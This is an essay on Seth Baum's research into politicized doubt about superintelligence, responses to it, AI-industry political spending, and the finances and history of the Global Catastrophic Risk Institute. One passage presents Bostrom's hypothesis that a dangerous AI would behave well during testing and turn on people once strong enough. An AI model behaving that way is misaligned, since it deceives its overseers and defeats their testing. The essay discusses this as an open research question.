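Baum nevertheless thought that politicized doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than doubt about tobacco or climate change. He gave four reasons:

- The people best placed to judge the risk include those who would build the technology, and they and their employers may not want restrictions. Baum compares this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
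- Doubt is already common in mainstream computer science, so a company could find credible skeptics who have no financial ties to it.
- The uncertainty is hard to resolve. Climate science rests on physics that one can demonstrate in a simple laboratory experiment, but nobody has an equally simple account of intelligence, and testing a superintelligence might itself be catastrophic.
- Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu had AGI projects and also influenced what the public saw and read, an advantage that tobacco companies never had.

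Expertise and uncertainty can also help those who warn about superintelligence. A warning from someone building the technology is hard to dismiss as ignorant, and nobody can prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be dangerous. The burden of proof largely determines which side uncertainty helps. Baum observes that in some areas of policy regulators need robust evidence of harm before they can act, and there uncertainty clearly favors the industry.

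Companies might also do the reverse and profess concern, hoping to avoid regulation by looking responsible. Baum likens this to "greenwashing", in which a polluting company advertises its care for the environment. A company might also praise its own safety measures and cast doubt on its rivals'. These possibilities are sensible, but together they make the forecast hard to refute, because a company that denies the risk and one that stresses it could both be trying to avoid regulation. Baum gave a narrower version that is easier to test in the October newsletter, where he saw potential for much more politicized skepticism, "especially if government regulation becomes a serious prospect".

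### Preventing misinformation

Baum uses "misinformation" to mean false or inaccurate information, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose. Misinformation is hard to correct because a correction does not erase the old belief from memory. In one kind of experiment, people read a story that attributed a fire to volatile chemicals and then learned that no such chemicals had been present. They could repeat the correction when asked, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

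Baum concluded that it is often better to prevent misinformation than to correct it. However, researchers have studied correction far more than prevention, so there is less evidence for the strategies he prefers, and he called them more speculative. He proposed five:

- educating prominent people who speak about superintelligence;
- damaging the reputations of those who spread false claims;
- mobilizing against institutions that spread them, as Google's employees did in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI program;
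- steering journalists toward open questions, such as how governments should regulate AI, so that they can cover two sides without giving a false claim equal time;
- using the law.

Baum modeled the first strategy on an effort to teach television weather forecasters about global warming. Many Americans get most of their environmental science from these forecasters, who as a group had been more skeptical about global warming than most other Earth scientists. Their expertise is in the weather over the next few days rather than climate trends over decades. Climate scientists therefore ran short courses for them, hoping the forecasters would pass on what they learned. Baum thought most AI researchers were in a similar position, since they worked on systems for particular tasks but reporters asked them about AGI.

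The comparison explains well why a real expert can be a poor guide to a neighboring subject, but it is less useful as a plan for teaching AI researchers. Climate scientists had established findings to teach, while experts on superintelligence disagreed about whether it was possible, so a course might only have passed on the teacher's opinion. Some of the researchers might also have known more than the teacher about how AI systems work.

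Baum's legal example is *United States v. Philip Morris*. In 1999 the Department of Justice sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations under a law against organized crime, arguing that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. A federal court ruled against them in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. (Baum writes that the court found them "guilty", but the correct term is "liable" because this was a civil case.) The decision was powerful, but it took ten years and came after decades of deception.

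Baum doubted that the law could do much about superintelligence. AI changes too quickly for a court to spend ten years deciding which claims are correct, and nobody can establish the truth about a future technology as firmly as the link between smoking and cancer. He added that superintelligence might transform society so much that existing legal systems became irrelevant. The government's case against the tobacco companies was also about deception, which would be hard to prove here because a company that says superintelligence is impossible may simply believe it.

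### Correcting it afterwards

To correct false claims that have already spread, Baum recommends building expert consensus and publicizing it. Studies of global warming found that people are more likely to accept the science when told how much scientists agree, whatever their politics. There was little expert consensus about superintelligence, so he wanted experts to work toward one, starting with simple matters such as whether AGI projects exist.

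He also recommends *addressing people's motives* for believing something false. The prospect of a machine that outperforms humans may threaten people's sense of their own worth, so a speaker might begin by telling AI researchers that their work is impressive and valuable, and then explain why superintelligence is still worth considering. *Inoculation* means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it, and perhaps telling them why others spread it. Finally, a review of science teaching methods found that a *detailed explanation* of what is false, what is true and why worked best. It needs an audience's full attention, so it suits a classroom better than a television interview.

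### Who decides what is false?

Pinker's statement about AGI projects is easy to classify as misinformation because it was false when he made it, and anyone could check. But Baum also applies the word to one side of every unresolved dispute. For example, Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI would behave well during testing and turn on people once it was strong enough. The AI developer Ben Goertzel expects that such a system would reveal its flaws before it learned to hide them. Baum reasons that they cannot both be right about the same system, so one view must be misinformation, even though nobody yet knows which.

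This is true by his definition, but it stretches the word badly. Scientists often propose ideas that turn out to be false, and we don't normally accuse them of spreading misinformation. This matters because one of Baum's remedies is to punish people by damaging their reputations. He suggests spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Treating Bostrom or Goertzel the same way could discourage someone from defending a view that later proves correct.

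Part of Baum's answer is to avoid taking sides in the open disputes. He uses Pinker as his main example because Pinker's error is so clear, and says the unresolved claims need more careful analysis, including basic research. He thinks experts should reach consensus through their usual channels, such as articles and conferences, and only because the analysis supports it. In the August paper, he accepts that the skeptics may be right, and that even if they are wrong, regulation might do more harm than good.

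Baum advises using reputational penalties selectively. They can damage relations with people who may be building superintelligence, make the critic look like an enemy of free speech, and please a professional contrarian. These effects mostly harm the critic. He says much less about the risk that honest doubters will keep quiet, which is a more serious harm when the experts disagree.

The best evidence for such penalties also comes from a setting where someone can check the facts. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random group of US state legislators, warning them of the damage they could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false statements. Those legislators became significantly less likely to make false statements. Baum imagines similar fact-checking for scientists and other experts. Fact-checkers could test claims about the number of AGI projects,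 but not claims about what a superintelligence would do. Penalizing only claims that people can check now would protect most honest doubt, but it would also exclude most of the important disputes.

### The opposite charge

Baum left the politicization of *belief* in superintelligence for future research. As a comparison, he noted that people often overestimate the medical harm from nuclear power, and that the fossil fuel industry could exploit that fear.

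In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argued that belief in superintelligence already serves such a purpose and called it "a strategy for power". In his account, the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the people building the technology, who use them to present themselves as its only responsible guardians. This helps them attract huge investments and keep control of decisions. He also argued that governments meanwhile pay less attention to algorithms that control warehouse workers or help the police watch protesters. His argument is close to the presentists' old complaint but adds an accusation about motives.

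O'Sullivan is persuasive about incentives. A company that claims to be building the most important technology in history can justify a valuation that its profits would not support. The argument about regulation is weaker. O'Sullivan says the story of superintelligence helps companies secure "minimal regulation", but also complains that a US executive order placed its strictest obligations on the largest AI models. Companies trying to escape regulation would hardly want those obligations, unless they expected the rules to hurt their rivals more.

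Some people who warn about superintelligence, such as Bostrom, are academics with no AI product to sell. O'Sullivan replies that wealthy donors have paid for much of this research and shaped what people study. That could also apply to GCRI, which had recently received money mainly for AI. Baum acknowledges that deep concern about catastrophes can bias people toward believing in superintelligence, just as pride in the field of AI can bias them against it. These motives are a reason to check people's arguments more carefully, but not proof that the arguments are wrong.

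### What the industry did next

Regulation has since become a serious prospect, and parts of the AI industry have spent heavily to limit it. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors.

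This is opposition to regulation, which Baum expected from a profitable industry, rather than the doubt about risk that his paper examined. Someone can believe superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and still prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. The advertisements don't show what the donors think either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad casts doubt on the dangers of AI, though two ads cannot represent the whole set.

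The industry is also more divided than the tobacco comparison suggests. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores in a congressional primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

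The closest match to Baum's forecast is Jensen Huang, who doubts the risk, opposes new rules and has a large financial interest as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use. In September 2026, Huang said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, and urged governments to use existing laws instead of new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

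Even so, Huang may be sincere. The claim is also fairly narrow, since many people who worry about superintelligence would think extinction by 2030 unlikely, though few would put the chance at zero. Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang accused the AI leaders who issue warnings of having "ulterior reasons". This is the same charge O'Sullivan made, but it comes from someone inside the industry.

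Other developers have done the opposite of what Baum feared. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a general slowdown in AI development, while the US president, Chinese authorities and Huang dismissed their fears as scaremongering. The call could be sincere, or it could be the professed concern that Baum compared to greenwashing. There is some reason to suspect the latter of OpenAI, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked for restraint while Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a campaign for light regulation. But the two may disagree, so Brockman's donations do not show what Altman believes.

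So far, there is better evidence for organized opposition to regulation than for organized doubt about the risk. Neither Huang's interviews nor the election spending resembles the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which ran a long-term program to promote scientists useful to the industry. To show that an AI company's doubt or concern about the risk was political, researchers would need internal documents to compare with its public statements, as they had for ExxonMobil.

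## GCRI's 2019 plans, its $1.5 million appeal and what followed

In December 2018, Baum told readers of GCRI's newsletter that the institute might be at a turning point, and directed them to a series of blog posts about its achievements, plans and finances. In a short version on the EA Forum, he wrote that GCRI had published six high-quality papers and led the outreach to Congress with about 1.5 full-time workers and $140,000, which he called unusually cost-effective.

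The six papers are probably those the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described in its annual report: the two nuclear war models, the two papers on superintelligence, and the papers on asteroids and long-term trajectories. That list omits the reconciliation paper, a paper on nanotechnology and another on the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel, so six may be an undercount. Spending of $140,000 works out to about $23,000 per paper for six papers, or about $16,000 for nine, but the money also paid for outreach, mentoring and fundraising.

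The $140,000 GCRI spent was less than the work would have cost at normal salaries. Baum often took pay well below the market rate, as he explained in GCRI's post on its finances, and occasionally took outside jobs. Barrett and de Neufville spent most of their time on other work to earn a living.

### The plans for 2019

GCRI planned work on seven topics: the aftermath of global catastrophe, AI, cross-risk evaluation and prioritization, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, and solutions and strategy. The list was more than it expected to manage in a year, and the mix would depend largely on what donors would fund.

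AI was the largest topic, partly because many funders asked for it. GCRI wanted to study the people who build AI, the institutions that support or constrain them, and the groups that shape the debate, so that it could look for solutions that made sense to them. It hoped to borrow ideas from older fields, especially research on climate change.

In one project, GCRI planned to study cooperation on AI ethics and safety using research on collective action by scholars such as Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them. AI developers may face a similar problem, since all could benefit if everyone took care, but each could gain by cutting corners while the others were careful. GCRI also planned to apply its knowledge of nuclear weapons to AI and international security, to follow and engage with the US government's work on AI, and to continue studying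 debates over AI risk.

In a smaller project, GCRI considered whether people should choose an AI system's ethical values or let the system learn them by observing humans, and perhaps other animals. It did not expect the project to become a significant focus.

GCRI was less confident about its plans for risk analysis. Its earlier work on AI risk had relied on published literature, and GCRI was now interviewing experts to find details that the literature missed. The interviews took so long that GCRI had begun to wonder whether they were worth the time. It decided to finish the current round and then consider what further analysis, if any, to do. GCRI was candid in telling donors this, because it presented risk analysis as one of its main strengths.

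GCRI planned outreach on nuclear war to three audiences. The easiest to reach were donors and other organizations in its field, who already asked for its advice. It also wanted to ask policymakers how nuclear winter and damage to the world economy might affect nuclear weapons policy. Most policy discussions ignored these effects, on the assumption that nuclear war would be so terrible that the only sensible policy was to prevent it. GCRI had previously studied "winter-safe deterrence", or ways to deter attack without arsenals large enough to cause nuclear winter.

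GCRI's most ambitious plan was to persuade both sides of the international disarmament debate to support whichever policy reduced the total risk to the world. Its models could not yet estimate that total.

### The work that donors would not fund

GCRI called cross-risk work its "conceptual heart" but had never received significant funding for it. One question in this work was whether nuclear power would reduce the risk from climate change by more than it increased the risk of nuclear war.

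Long-term nanotechnology raises a similar question. Machines that build things atom by atom might help with climate change but make AI more dangerous. GCRI therefore did not know whether the subject deserved more public attention, and suggested that donors start with small grants to people whose work would attract little notice. So few researchers remained in the field that journals struggled to find reviewers. One journal published a paper by Baum and Steven Umbrello, a former GCRI junior associate, after a single review instead of the usual two or three.

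GCRI argued that a little research on priorities could greatly improve large decisions. As an invented example, suppose a foundation plans to spend $10 million on one risk, and a $100,000 study has a 10% chance of finding another risk on which the same money would do twice as much good. On average, the study would do as much good as an extra $1 million for the original plan, or ten times its cost.

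However, the study is only worth that much if the foundation is willing to switch. A donor who has already decided to fund AI gains nothing from it, which may explain much of the lack of interest. The study also has to produce a clear answer, and GCRI's own work on nuclear war and asteroids suggests this would be hard.

### What the $1.5 million would buy

The money would pay Baum, Barrett and de Neufville to work full-time for three years and leave a modest fund for new staff, contract work and other expenses. It came to $500,000 a year, about three and a half times the 2018 budget. GCRI's parent organization, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, charged 6.5% for administration, which would take about $97,500 of the total.

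Gordon Irlam soon gave GCRI $250,000, one sixth of its goal and more than the roughly $200,000 it had raised in its best previous year. The gift paid for Baum and de Neufville to do research and outreach on AI in 2019, or $125,000 per person. At that rate, three people for three years would cost $1.125 million, leaving $375,000 of the $1.5 million goal for everything else. The gift did not cover Barrett or the neglected cross-risk work.

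The best argument for the appeal was that GCRI already knew whom it would hire. Some organizations in the field had money but struggled to find senior people, while GCRI had two experienced researchers who could start immediately. Because it had no central office, it could also recruit people who were unwilling to move. GCRI expected to meet other good candidates and recommend them to its peers.

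GCRI also hoped to advise donors on where else to give, which created a conflict of interest as long as it was short of money itself. A three-year grant would have eased the conflict but not ended it, since GCRI would eventually need to ask the same donors for more.

### Why GCRI had raised so little

Baum gave four reasons for GCRI's small budgets. Organizations often need to be large to attract large grants, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem. Few funders supported work on global catastrophic risk, and government programs such as the National Science Foundation's generally preferred to fund work on risks that seemed more probable and less speculative. GCRI had received some money from a Department of Homeland Security program that was no longer active. Donors also preferred to fund work on specific risks. Finally, Baum admitted, "I have not always been the most capable fundraiser."

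The shortage of funders is a weak explanation for GCRI's limited funding in AI, because spending in that field was growing. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, total spending rose from $3.28 million in 2015 to a forecast $10.5 million in 2017, while GCRI's own spending fell in 2017 to about $117,000. GCRI was the main long-standing center for AI strategy but was much smaller than Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

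Being small did not hold back every group either. AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, spent about $90,000 in 2018 but had just over $400,000 and planned to quadruple its spending. One example cannot refute the chicken-and-egg explanation, but it makes the other two reasons look more important: GCRI wanted to do work that donors did not want to fund, and its director was not especially good at persuading them.

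### Were its papers a good buy?

In the appeal, GCRI quoted a donor's review of AI safety organizations from the end of 2017, which called GCRI's 2017 budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". The reviewer was less impressed by the reconciliation paper and doubted that anyone would accept its proposal. To the reviewer, persuading people worried about near-term AI to stop criticizing long-term concerns seemed about as hard as persuading them to share those concerns.

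In December 2018 the reviewer again praised how much GCRI produced for its budget. The reviewer's closest comparison was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also produced strategy papers on several risks and spent about $1 million a year. GCRI had not clearly produced less in total, so the reviewer judged it the better choice and decided to donate to it again. The reviewer had looked at many alternatives but was already a GCRI supporter.

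The review also considered whether GCRI should grow. Paying its existing researchers to work full-time seemed a relatively low-risk way to expand. But small organizations often owe their productivity to their founders and become less productive as they grow, and Baum seemed to have done most of GCRI's work in 2018. GCRI had about $280,000 after Irlam's gift, enough for two years at its 2018 spending rate but less than seven months at the rate it wanted.

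The reviewer had doubts about some of the papers. One of them, which GCRI announced in January 2018, applied a risk model to the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. It interpreted each man's views as probabilities and combined them according to how likely each was to be right. If *w* is the analyst's confidence in Bostrom, the combined probability is:

*w × Bostrom's probability + (1 − w) × Goertzel's probability*

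The reviewer objected that this just reflects the analysts' own opinion, because they choose *w*. That is a fair criticism of the final number, but breaking the dispute into parts can still show which disagreement affects the answer most.

Adam Gleave, who had also given money to GCRI, advised it to focus more on quality and less on quantity. Gleave had won a "donor lottery", in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who allocates it. GCRI told the reviewer it had made changes to do this. A year later, in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Baum wrote that the institute had been writing more slowly to maintain its standards and might have become too cautious.

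More importantly, papers per dollar is a poor measure of risk reduction, because a paper reduces a risk only if it leads someone to act differently. GCRI had also come to value outreach above further research, so by its own view, a count of papers measures the less important part of its work.

The reviewer counted papers because they were easier to assess, and largely ignored outreach because it was hard to know who deserved credit for it. The reviewer also thought that pressing governments to regulate AI could turn AI researchers against safety work. The reviewer therefore gave GCRI little or no credit for its largest outreach activity of 2018. There is good evidence that GCRI produced research cheaply, but nobody showed how much donors' money had reduced risk.

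### Growth in 2019 and 2020

GCRI hired de Neufville full-time in 2019 as director of communications. Jared Brown, who had worked at the Congressional Research Service, joined that March as special advisor for government affairs. The annual budget rose to about $250,000, half of what the appeal had sought. GCRI did not report bringing Barrett on full-time.

By the time of its year-end report, GCRI had five publications for 2019, including a book review in *Science* and an essay for BBC Future. That is about $50,000 per publication, more than twice the 2018 figure. By this measure GCRI had become much less efficient as it grew, as the reviewer had feared, but one year's count is weak evidence because several papers were still in peer review and de Neufville needed time to settle into the job. None of the five publications reported results from the expert interviews.

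One of them, on whether countries should prepare to use nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, was the kind of cross-risk study that GCRI had struggled to fund. Such a program could prevent an impact but might also make nuclear war more likely. Even if nuclear war is a much larger risk than asteroids, the program could still reduce total risk if it prevented many impacts and made war only slightly more likely.

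GCRI also continued its outreach, taking part in discussions about the international panel on AI that France and Canada had proposed and that became the Global Partnership on AI. Its staff attended a United Nations conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. GCRI said it had made valuable contributions but, as with Congress, gave little detail about what changed. It did no work that year on nanotechnology or the aftermath of catastrophe.

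GCRI's clearest new achievement was an advising program for people who wanted to work on global catastrophic risk. The program involved more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior scholars. GCRI held 40 individual sessions and made 27 introductions. The main expense was a $150 telephone subscription, not counting staff time. The turnout shows demand for advice, especially from people who lived far from others in the field, but the figures don't measure how many participants found work or did anything differently as a result.

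GCRI's money at the end of 2019 would last until the beginning of 2021, and it again asked for up to $1.5 million. It continued to receive grants, which GCRI announced one at a time. These are the main ones, starting with Irlam's first gift:

| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI work in 2019 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | GCRI's work |
| Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI work in 2020 |
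| Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $140,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $209,000 | General support |

Together they come to $909,000, about 60% of the original goal, and GCRI had smaller donors as well. The appeal was more successful than the 2019 budget suggests, but the money arrived in pieces, so GCRI never had the three years of security it had asked for. More than half of the money was for AI work. Irlam reasoned that technical researchers might work out how to make AGI safe, and that much would then depend on whether anyone followed their recommendations. The $349,000 in general support at least let GCRI choose its own subjects.

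GCRI also hired McKenna Fitzgerald as project manager and research assistant, and Andrea Owe as a research associate. Owe worked mainly on ethics and AI, which GCRI had not expected to become a significant focus. GCRI's plans for AI led to two papers that Baum and colleagues published in 2021. One reviewed collective action on AI, to which they had wanted to apply Ostrom's research, and the other examined how people inside and outside companies could direct corporate AI toward the public interest.

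### From five people to one

The core team peaked at five members in 2021 and 2022, then shrank. In late 2024, Barrett took a job at the Department of Homeland Security that prevented him from continuing as director of research. Baum announced that Barrett would remain a senior advisor. This left Baum as the only member of the core team.

In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report*, Baum wrote that the institute had considered disbanding. He again mentioned that funders preferred work on specific risks, but took "full responsibility" for GCRI's small size and said he should have done many things differently a long time ago. This went much further than his 2018 admission that he was not always a capable fundraiser.

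The decline is some evidence against the idea that GCRI mainly needed to grow to attract larger grants, since it grew to five people and could not keep them. A supporter could reply that five is still small and that nobody tested the original proposal, because GCRI never received the full sum at the start. Both points are reasonable, but anyone considering a similar appeal today would want to know how the organization planned to pay its staff in the fourth year.

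GCRI kept working at its smaller size. Its five new publications in 2024, the same number as in 2019, included a survey of 168 scientists and other experts on the origin of COVID-19. Another paper examined whether large language models could take over the world and found that current models fell short of the necessary abilities. GCRI had also run the advising program every year since 2019. In 2024 it advised 23 people, fewer than half as many as in the first year.

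Since then, Baum has turned to American politics, writing seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk between April 2025 and July 2026. Their subjects include corruption, government procedure and how citizens organize to change policy. He has also written about AI and cybersecurity, and about the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In March 2026, GCRI published a collection of articles by outside experts on world peace.

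Baum's account of this work gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is unclear whether GCRI's finances have recovered. GCRI has continued the cross-risk research that donors were reluctant to fund. In August 2026, Baum and four co-authors with military and security expertise published a report on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk through technology research, environmental damage and disaster response as well as war.
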